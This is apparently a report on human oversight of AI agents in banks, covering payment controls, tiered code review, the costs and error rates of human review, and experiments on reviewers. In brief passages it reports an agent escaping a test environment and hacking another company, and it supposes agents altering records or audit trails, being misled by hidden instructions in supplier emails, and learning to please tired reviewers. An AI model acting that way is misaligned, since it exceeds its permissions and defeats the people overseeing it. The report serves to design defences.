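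The draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. Dual authorisation normally requires two people to agree, but the draft doesn't specify whether the agent can count as one of them. If it can, one employee's approval satisfies the rule, and a $5 million payment gets the same check as a $50,000 one. A bank that wants more protection should require two people to each check the source records, though two people can still approve a fraud together.

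The draft also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that an agent's payment instructions go through a person before execution. The agent can add an instruction to a queue but holds no credentials for sending money. Agents sometimes get past the limits set for them. CNA reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most banks already block external agents from authorising transactions in their systems, according to CNA's November report.

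Read strictly, this control requires a person to release every payment. A bank with thousands of payments a day would probably have that person release them in large batches, which protects very little. In a looser version, separate payment software releases the low-risk payments and holds the rest, using fixed rules that the agent cannot edit. No person checks the low-risk payments, but the agent still has no access to the money.

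The third control is an audit trail of the agent's transactions. When the bank discovers a bad payment, it can search the trail for others to the same account, although the trail doesn't stop bad payments itself. The agent must not be able to rewrite the trail. Kang proposes storage that accepts new entries but no edits, with each entry mathematically linked to the one before, so that any later tampering can be detected.

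### Graduated review of agent-written code

Banks also use agents to write software, and approving one software change can affect far more people than approving one payment. For example, a reviewer who approves a change to the credit approval threshold affects every future applicant.

Kang argues that if banks reviewed all agent-written code at the usual pace, they would use up the time that agents save, while reviewing none of it would break regulators' rules. The Bank of Thailand, for example, requires human participation or oversight when banks use AI to approve credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals or transfers. Kang's framework therefore sorts coding tasks into three tiers based on whether the code affects a function that regulators want people to oversee, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can reverse the change and whether personal data is involved.

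Kang illustrates the tiers with a fictional bank. Changing the credit approval threshold falls in the strictest tier. The agent must stop before it writes any code so that a person can review its plan and may modify it, and a person must approve the finished work before deployment. For a new transfer screen in the mobile app, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves only the deployment. Kang calls this middle tier "human-over-the-loop", even though it still requires a person's approval. Adding a field to an internal log needs no approval, and the bank monitors the result.

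The early approval in the strictest tier is the most useful idea here for payments. A reviewer can question a plan more easily than 2,000 lines of finished code. In the same way, a bank can check a new supplier before the first invoice arrives, when the reviewer has no deadline to meet and no plausible paperwork to discount.

The framework is supposed to assign the strictest tier when the classification is uncertain. However, Kang's rules test whether code is customer-facing before they test how certain the classification is, so a customer-facing task goes straight to the middle tier even if it is unclear whether the task also affects credit approval. Testing for certainty first would fix this. A bank that combines several payment triggers should check for the same mistake.

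Kang also lets a task move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, if there were no anomalies, reviewers rejected fewer than 5% and compliance staff agree. Any anomaly moves it back up at once. Twenty is a small number, since an agent whose deployments go wrong one time in 20 would still have a 36% chance of 20 clean ones in a row. Kang estimates that graduated review would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of agentic coding, but this estimate comes from a productivity model, not a trial at a bank.

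### A payments agent with 10,000 payments a day

Suppose a bank's agent prepares 10,000 supplier payments a day. Separate payment software checks each one against five triggers, releases those that set off none, and holds the rest for a person to review.

| Trigger | Threshold | Payments held per day |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $50,000 or more, counting all payments to the same payee that day | 190 |
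| New counterparty | First payment to an account, or account details changed in the past 30 days | 210 |
| Hard to reverse | Instant or foreign payment of $5,000 or more | 70 |
| Records disagree | Invoice and purchase order don't match | 60 |
| Outside the mandate | Country or type of expense not on the agent's list | 20 |

The counts for each trigger add up to 550, but 50 payments meet two triggers, so staff review 500 payments. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours of staff time a day. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 500 hours. If an employee can review for six hours a day, the bank needs five reviewers with the triggers and 84 without them.

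The fraudulent $48,000 payment from earlier would get past the amount threshold check. The new-counterparty trigger would stop it because someone had recently changed the supplier's account details, provided the software takes the date of that change from a record the agent cannot edit. A reviewer could then phone the supplier on its old number.

That phone call takes longer than three minutes, though. If each of the 210 new-counterparty checks took ten minutes, the daily total would rise from 25 hours to 49.5. A bank that hires for 25 hours has in effect decided that its reviewers will not make those calls. Dual authorisation would add only two hours a day if 40 payments exceeded $250,000 and each needed a second reviewer for three minutes.

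Payments can also arrive faster than reviewers can check them. If five reviewers can clear 100 payments an hour and 200 arrive in the last hour before the bank's payment deadline, either half the payments wait until the next day or the reviewers halve their time on each to 90 seconds. The bank could give the agent an earlier deadline or move staff to the busy hour.

The other 9,500 payments go out without human review. At an average of $2,000 each, they come to $19 million a day. The amount trigger limits what the bank can lose to any one payee in a day but not its total daily loss, so the bank might also stop automatic release once the day's unreviewed payments pass $25 million.

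The bank can choose the thresholds by testing them on last year's payments, including the ones it now knows were wrong. Lowering the amount threshold to $10,000 might hold another 900 payments a day, raising the total to 1,400 payments and 70 hours of review. Whether the extra 45 hours are worthwhile depends on how many errors the reviewers would catch and how many good payments they would wrongly stop.

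### What review costs

If a reviewer costs the bank $40 an hour, a three-minute check costs $2. Checking every payment would cost $20,000 a day, while checking 500 would cost $1,000.

McKinsey estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, often account for only 20% to 25%. These general estimates exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. On these figures, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by 10% to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by at least 35%.

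McKinsey therefore advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler. A bank can do this well by cleaning up its supplier records, so that fewer invoices fail to match. Raising the amount threshold from $50,000 to $100,000 is a bad way to do it, though it also reduces the number of payments that reach a reviewer and the savings may look the same in the budget.

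In the payments example, a person reviews 5% of cases. For customer account opening, McKinsey would expect risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs. Reviewing that share of 10,000 daily payments would take 50 to 100 hours a day.

A bank can afford to keep a useful human review, even if it is the largest remaining variable cost, when using agents saves enough overall. In McKinsey's illustration, two to four teams of people oversee the five to seven agents needed to open an account, and the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

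Oversight's share of total cost also makes a poor target because it depends on what everything else costs. CNA reports that McKinsey has warned token spending could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, since agents that communicate with each other use tokens quickly. Suppose that, of every $100 spent, $72 goes to oversight and $23 to tokens. If the token bill triples, oversight's share falls to about half, even though the reviewers are doing the same work.

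### Letting AI filter what people see

A bank can also use a second AI system to decide which cases need a person's attention. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026), the Board accepted in its June draft that people cannot monitor every step in real time as agents spread. Some securities regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which their international organisation, IOSCO, calls "AI as a judge".

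In the payments example, a second system might examine the 500 held payments and clear 300 as harmless, cutting the reviewers' work from 25 hours a day to 10. Alternatively, it might search the 9,500 unheld payments for anything odd that the fixed triggers missed, such as an invoice whose wording matches one from an unrelated company. This would add work, but mistakes would be less serious, because a false alarm takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, while a wrongly cleared payment loses its only human check. A cautious bank would start by letting the system add cases, and allow it to remove them only after comparing its choices with the reviewers' for some time.

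The main limit on this approach is that the agent and the filter can make the same mistakes. If they use the same model, or models trained on similar data, they may misread an invoice in the same way. A supplier's email with hidden instructions for AI systems could mislead both if both read it. The Asian Banker notes the Board's concern that reliance on a few model providers could make institutions behave alike, and a single bank can have the same problem with its agent and its filter.

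The Financial Stability Board says that comparing one AI system's output with another's is most helpful when the second uses different data or methods, so buying the filter from another company may not be enough. If both systems read a supplier record that the agent has altered, both will find that the account numbers match. A simple rule that compares the account with the one the bank paid last month would detect the change, because it uses information the agent never touched.

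Reviewers also don't see the payments that the filter clears, so the bank can send them a random sample. Checking 20 a day would take only an hour. This would reveal a filter that is often wrong, but if only one cleared payment in 1,000 is bad, the sample would include one about every 50 working days. The Board holds institutions and individuals accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, so a named manager should approve the filter's settings and any later change to them.

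## When review can catch errors: the theory

A reviewer can correct the system's wrong decisions but can also overturn right ones, so the effect of a review depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false reversal rate, f, is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns.

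For each decision, the reviewer removes p·d errors on average and adds (1 − p)·f. If both kinds of error cost the same and review is free, review helps only if:

p·d > (1 − p)·f

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 2% of the right ones. She removes 60 of the 100 errors but overturns 198 of the 9,900 right decisions, so the bank ends up with 238 errors instead of 100. Because right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, even a small f (the share of right decisions overturned) adds many errors.

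Solving for p gives a break-even error rate of f/(d + f), which is 3.2% for this reviewer. If the system is wrong less often than that, she adds more errors than she removes.

People who see a model's predictions can still make less accurate judgments than the model. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw predictions from a model that was 90% accurate, but their own final judgments were only 76% accurate. Even if they corrected none of the model's mistakes, they must have rejected more than 15% of its correct predictions.

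### Unequal costs and the price of a check

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision that goes through, M the cost of a false reversal and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review then pays if:

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + k

Ignoring the cost of review, the reviewer above is worth having if a missed error costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false reversal. That is plausible for payments, where a late fee is usually much smaller than a lost payment. In lending, a reviewer who wrongly overturns an approval also harms the applicant, so a bank that counts only its own losses will set M too low.

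The time a check takes also depends on how thorough it is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts written by AI, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was better than none only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. But one lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts, and three caught 48%. If 5% of drafts are faulty, a single lookup saves an average of 9.6 minutes per draft for 3 minutes of work, while a full check saves 30 minutes for 27. Almost every AI review checked either nothing or everything. For low-risk payments, a bank could use a partial check by having staff verify only the account number.

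### Sending the reviewer the right cases

Now suppose that software picks out 500 riskier cases containing 60 of the 100 errors, and the bank sends only those to the same reviewer. The error rate in her queue is 12%, well above her break-even rate. She corrects 36 errors and overturns about 8.8 of the 440 right decisions, which leaves about 73 errors in total.

The table also uses illustrative costs of $500 for a missed error, $25 for a false reversal and, as in the earlier payments example, $2 for a three-minute check.

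| | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskier 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 60 | 36 |
| Right decisions overturned | 198 | 8.8 |
| Errors left | 238 | 72.8 |
| Saved by corrections | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost of false reversals | $4,950 | $220 |
| Cost of review | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Net gain | $5,050 | $16,780 |

At these costs, reviewing everything is better than reviewing nothing, even though it more than doubles the number of errors. But the bank loses $11,730 by reviewing the other 9,500 cases, because only 40 of them are wrong. It would do better to spend some of that money finding out where the errors are.

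The example assumes that d and f are the same in both queues, which may not be true. A reviewer who finds one error in every eight or nine cases will probably pay closer attention, but the risky cases may also be harder to judge.

Routing also leaves 40 errors that no reviewer sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The AI could not detect some kinds of error. Even when it flagged every error of the other kinds, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. This is another reason to sample the cases that the software classifies as safe.

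### Why a more accurate AI is harder to check

Suppose an update cuts the system's error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Only 10 of the 10,000 decisions are now wrong, and a reviewer who still catches 60% of them corrects six. She does more harm than good if she overturns more than six of the 9,990 right decisions. Her false reversal rate must therefore be about 0.06% or less for her review to be useful, compared with 0.6% before the update.

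A reviewer's detection rate may fall too, since the errors that remain are often the hardest to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs of different people that one of four commercial face-recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. At stricter settings, the algorithms made fewer false matches, but reviewers were less likely to catch the ones that remained. The reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided, so deference to it cannot explain the result. They also caught some algorithms' mistakes more often than others', although the four were about equally accurate. A bank choosing software to check customers' identities should therefore test whether its staff can spot each product's mistakes.

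When errors are rare, a reviewer can respond by intervening less. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong decisions from right ones) from her response bias (how much suspicion she needs before she acts). If she demands stronger evidence, she catches a smaller share of wrong decisions (d) and also wrongly flags a smaller share of right ones (f). Only greater sensitivity, perhaps from better information or more time, can raise d without raising f.

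In the standard version of the theory, the reviewer with d = 60% and f = 2% could become more cautious about overturning decisions, lowering f to 0.1% and d to about 22%. Over the original 10,000 decisions, she would correct 22 errors and create 10, leaving 88, which is fewer than the system makes alone. But she would overturn only 32 decisions, so she could easily be mistaken for a rubber stamp.

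### What the override rate hides

The override rate, the share of all reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, equals p·d + (1 − p)·f. It counts good and bad changes together, so it cannot show which the reviewer is making. The table compares five reviewers who each see the same 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | d | f | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1% | 0 |
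| Overturns 1 in 100 at random | 1% | 1% | 1% | 198 |
| Original example | 60% | 2% | 2.58% | 238 |
| Cautious | 22% | 0.1% | 0.32% | 88 |
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one override at the same rate. The reviewer who overrides most often leaves the most errors, so a bank that treated frequent overrides as a sign of diligence would reward the wrong person.

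In a small sample, even an override rate of zero is little evidence that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. At a 1% error rate, there is about a 60% chance that 50 decisions in a row are all right, and a perfect reviewer would then change none of them. If a reviewer overrides none of 10,000 decisions and the bank knows that some of them were wrong, it has good evidence of rubber-stamping.

A change in the override rate is more informative than its level. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, and whether they spend longer on more complex work. A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved or that its reviewers have stopped checking its work. If reviewers also spend the same 40 seconds on a one-page file and a 30-page one, the second explanation becomes much more likely. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking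 is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, which a timed reviewer can do by leaving a file open without reading it.

### Seeded test cases

A bank can measure the detection rate by placing known errors, called seeded test cases, in the review queue. For example, it could copy a genuine invoice, change the account number and see whether the reviewer notices. If she approves the payment, separate software must stop it.

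If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 seeded errors, her estimated detection rate is 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, so her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. This is enough to show that she doesn't simply approve everything, but not to rank her against a colleague who caught 27. Halving the margin would take 200 seeded errors. Without seeding, the bank would have to recheck about 5,000 decisions thoroughly to find 50 natural errors.

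Seeded errors do not measure false reversals, which the bank can find by rechecking the decisions that the reviewer overturned. In the original example, the reviewer overturned 258 decisions, and a careful second reviewer would find that 198 of them had been correct.

The estimate also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A bank that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

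*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes two ways to build test cases with known errors. A firm can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse past AI mistakes that people corrected, which are more realistic but exclude any kind of mistake that nobody has noticed. With either method, reviewers may learn to recognise the tests.

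Yin and colleagues mainly study how seeded cases affect effort. In a simple version of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches that share of the AI's errors, at a cost to her of e²/2. If she earns a bonus R for every case that ends up right, her best choice is e = p·R, where p is the AI's error rate. To get an effort of 0.6, the firm must offer a bonus of 60 when 1% of the AI's decisions are wrong and 600 when 0.1% are. As the AI improves, she can collect nearly all her bonuses by approving everything unread. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for accuracy, the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

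Suppose 5% of cases contain planted errors and the firm pays a bonus only for catching those. A bonus of 12 is then enough for an effort of 0.6, however accurate the AI is. But the model leaves out false reversals. If a bank paid staff for every planted error they caught and did not penalise them for stopping good payments, they would soon stop many good payments. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a gentler use of planted errors, in which missing one leads to a break, a change of task or retraining.

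### Why reviewers miss errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks monitoring into three requirements. The relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. If an agent has overwritten a supplier's account number and the old one appears nowhere on the screen, even the most attentive reviewer will miss the fraud.

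Rare errors make it hard to stay attentive. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 payments, and each clean run is a reason to look less closely at the next payment. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that shifting attention away from a reliable system can be rational, but that a long period without bad consequences may produce "learned carelessness". Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so asking reviewers to concentrate harder is unlikely to work for long.

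Fatigue and time pressure make this worse in different ways. A tired reviewer may look at the changed account number without noticing the change, while a rushed one may never open the page it is on. A break helps the tired reviewer but not the rushed one, who needs fewer cases.

Anchoring affects how reviewers read the evidence they do see. If the system has labelled an applicant high risk, a loan officer tends to notice a missed card payment and overlook ten years of steady employment. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this effect was partly countered when people had to think about a case for themselves first, though they were less willing to accept a system that required this.

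Showing reviewers more of the AI's work may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small but consequential errors. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In a bank, this added confidence could be harmful because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague.

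Incentives can discourage even an alert reviewer from acting. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. Delays are also much easier to notice than bad approvals, since a supplier whose payment is late will phone that afternoon, while a wrong payment may not be discovered for months, if at all. Sterz and colleagues add that reviewers who must file a report on every override may leave a decision alone if they don't think they can justify changing it.

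### Does reviewing wear down the reviewer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems grow with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a system takes over more work, its operators get less practice, but they must still step in when it fails, often when the work is hardest. An underwriter who has spent three years approving AI drafts may struggle to assess an unusual factory fire risk from scratch, and new recruits may never learn to do so.

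They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat a reviewer's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it to train the next version. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agent learns to produce more of them, which makes careful review less likely. The loop requires approvals to feed into training or evaluation, so a bank can weaken it by independently checking a sample of approvals before they are used that way.

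Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share the work of keeping reviewers capable. Agents should ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and reviewers should record their own view before seeing the agent's output. Employers should rotate staff and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the underwriter, that might mean assessing a few applications a week alone, which would also show the insurer whether she can still do it.

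Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often while a long plan is still unfolding, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These reasons show that adapting to agents is harder, but not that it is impossible. Some of their evidence is also only loosely related to approval work, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A reviewer who investigates suspicious invoices all day may well keep or even improve her skills. The argument is strongest for staff who mostly click "approve" on work that they used to do themselves.

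Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and audit logs are part of the answer, but a tired reviewer still has to read the explanation, and it may be wrong. They reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because flexible systems will keep failing in ways nobody listed in advance. Under the error condition, some human review could become counterproductive as AI improves. That would be a reason to drop particular checks, but only once a bank's measurements of p, d and f show that this has happened.

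### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz and colleagues give the most precise account of what a reviewer needs. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they conclude that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome, so a stop button that doesn't work gives her none. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control means that she can choose a course of action and follow it through, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or the work is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

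The payments employee could have the first three and still release a suspicious payment because her team is behind on its monthly target. The Financial Stability Board's requirement of sufficient incentive addresses much the same problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that employers can influence intentions by making the work more motivating and satisfying, although good job design won't stop someone with a conflict of interest from acting on it.

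The main weakness of this account is that a bank could find all four conditions met and still not know whether its review reduces errors. The reviewer who turned 100 errors into 238 had the power to intervene, and she may have been rested, well informed and conscientious. Sterz and colleagues could answer that her knowledge was insufficient by definition, since she too often mistook right decisions for wrong ones. That would keep the definition consistent, but the bank would still have to measure d and f to discover that she failed it. The four conditions are more useful for finding out why a detection rate is low than for predicting the rate.

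### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents and finds two problems. First, most research suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them: they defer to bad advice, reject good advice and usually choose the wrong cases to override. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials and the public believe a person will catch the mistakes.

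Green is particularly critical of demands for more overrides. Green argues that an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve the algorithm or stop using it. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose credit model mishandles irregular income. Asking loan officers to watch for self-employed applicants is cheaper than fixing the model, and it lets the lender keep using a model it knows to be faulty.

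A system can meet the error condition and still be unfit for use. Green describes a facial recognition system whose matches, Detroit's police chief admitted, were wrong 96% of the time. The reviewer with d = 60% would reduce the false matches from 96 in every 100 to about 38, which is a large improvement but still a terrible basis for an arrest.

The best reply to Green is that the evidence counts against careless arrangements more than against human review itself. Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting human oversight altogether because of its failures, and cite cases in which people caught automated errors. Green accepts that staff at a US child welfare agency overrode many mistaken risk scores, and that it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. The routing example also shows that the same person can do harm with one queue and good with another, so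 an average over many studies can't settle whether a particular bank's review works.

This reply leaves most of Green's proposal intact. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. A bank has no equivalent of public approval, but its risk committee could require the evidence, for example by asking for a seeded trial before launch. Green also argues that good oversight can entrench a system whose purpose is unjust. Even a perfect detection rate would not resolve that objection, because the fault is in the system's purpose.

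### Who takes the blame

Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false match. According to Green, the police chief and all three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called sloppy. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks more of the responsibility lay with the chief, who chose the system, and the vendors, who supplied it.

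Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to a failure takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. An employee who releases 170 payments with one click could easily be blamed this way, because her name is on the approval and the log doesn't name the software's developer.

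The reviewer is sometimes at fault. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that several people can share this responsibility. It would be unfair to blame an employee who had ninety seconds and no access to the invoice, but she deserves some of the blame if she had the invoice, the time and the authority to refuse, and approved the payment without reading the invoice. Never holding reviewers responsible might also make them less careful, since Sterz and colleagues expect a sense of accountability to encourage attention.

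With AI agents, it can be hard to find anyone who meets these conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "tracing" requirement that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. It also argues that nobody can approve every action an agent takes during a long task. Whoever gave the agent its permissions has to be responsible for any step that no person approved.

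The law only partly settles how to divide the blame. Laux and Ruschemeier find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI and those that use it. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that organisations should not use human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. If a bank gives its payments employee ninety seconds for a check that takes ten minutes, the manager who set the limit is responsible for much of what she misses.

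## What controlled experiments found

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which decisions are wrong, so they can calculate the detection and false reversal rates that are missing from a bank's approval log. They can also change one part of the review at a time, such as the screen or the instructions. Few of these experiments involve lending, and even fewer involve people who work in finance.

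### Professionals with fair and biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI. In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

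The bankers chose whom to lend to, and the human-resources staff chose whom to hire. The applicants were 528 members of the public. In the lending version, each applicant had received a stake worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and had then decided how much to send back to the lender. Each banker saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned whatever one of the chosen applicants had sent back.

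About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men and, overall, Germans over Italians. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women instead. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap. The professionals did not correct the AI's bias, and they also added their own. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and these preferences influenced choices as much with either AI as without one.

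These professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average those with an AI earned no more than those without. A manager who tracked only their override rate would have seen a lot of independent judgement, but not that some of it reflected the reviewers' own biases.

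In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

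The experiment is limited because returning part of a €4.30 stake is very different from repaying a mortgage, and the bankers could not ask for a payslip. It also measured how much choices favoured one group, so it gives no detection rate for individual wrong decisions. Still, it is good evidence against assuming that a lender can leave a biased model in place because a trained person makes the final decision.

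### People, algorithms and the better of the two

An earlier study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), found that people were poor judges of when to trust an algorithm. Participants recruited online predicted whether borrowers would repay loans and how criminal defendants would behave before trial. Some worked alone, while others saw an algorithm's risk estimate, presented in several ways.

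The estimate made people's predictions more accurate. But no matter how Green and Chen presented it, participants could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own. They did not rely on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, and their responses to it were biased. The participants were online workers, not loan officers, but the Joint Research Centre later found a similar failure among professionals.

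In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to make the results worse when the AI was better.

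This fits the error condition, but it doesn't mean banks should remove the reviewer whenever the AI is better on average. In many laboratory tasks the person and the AI see the same facts, whereas a bank employee may know things that the AI doesn't. The average also doesn't reflect that some mistakes cost a bank more than others.

The experiments in the meta-analysis came out between 2020 and mid-2023, before agents were in wide use. Participants mostly received a prediction before deciding for themselves. In newer experiments, people decide whether to approve an action or code that an agent has already prepared, and some of these experiments report separately how many bad and good actions people stopped. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so more tasks now fall into the group where adding a person made results worse.

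### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Britain's FCA ran an experiment on explanations of credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in five cases. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. The algorithm had the wrong data about the applicant in one refusal, relied entirely on a past debt collection in another, and ignored an income of £280,000 in the third. Participants earned money for correct answers.

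Each person received one of four explanations. The table gives the share of people who challenged each wrongful refusal and the share who felt confident they could challenge a bad decision.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one fact | Income ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the facts it used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
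| The facts it used, with their sources and typical values | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Explaining more of the algorithm's logic made people more confident but less accurate overall. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may make the error harder to notice, or may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule made sense. The second explanation fits the large drop in accuracy after people saw the rule. Someone who reads that the algorithm refuses anyone with a recent debt collection, and then sees that an applicant has one, may feel that they have finished checking.

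This affects the explanations that refused borrowers receive under EU law. An accurate account of the procedure may help applicants spot a wrong figure in their file but make them less likely to object to a bad rule. Lenders could also list the facts that the algorithm ignored, since participants who saw all the available data were best at noticing an omission.

Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than none. The participants also took the role of borrowers. No financial regulator seems to have published a similar experiment on the employees who review credit decisions, although those employees see far more cases and may learn which rules go wrong.

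Other experiments also found that explanations raised people's trust in AI more than their ability to detect its errors. In a loan approval task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who could question a chat assistant about the AI understood the AI better and trusted it more than people with an ordinary dashboard of explanations. Both groups relied on the AI's advice too much, and an assistant built on a large language model made this worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), no form of explanation improved people's reliance on AI advice. Explanations with examples made predictions seem easier to interpret, but people who saw them followed more wrong advice.

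The redesigned display of an agent's recorded steps in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* had a similar effect. The 12 participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, even when the agent was mistaken.

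*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan experiment in which counterfactual explanations did better than other kinds. These explanations show the reviewer what would have changed the result, for example that the AI would have approved the applicant with an income £4,000 higher. They raised overall accuracy, and people relied on the AI more when it was right. Reviewers therefore wrongly reversed the AI less often (a lower false reversal rate), which is valuable, but a bank that wants its staff to catch more of the AI's errors needs a different method.

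### Confidence scores and deciding first

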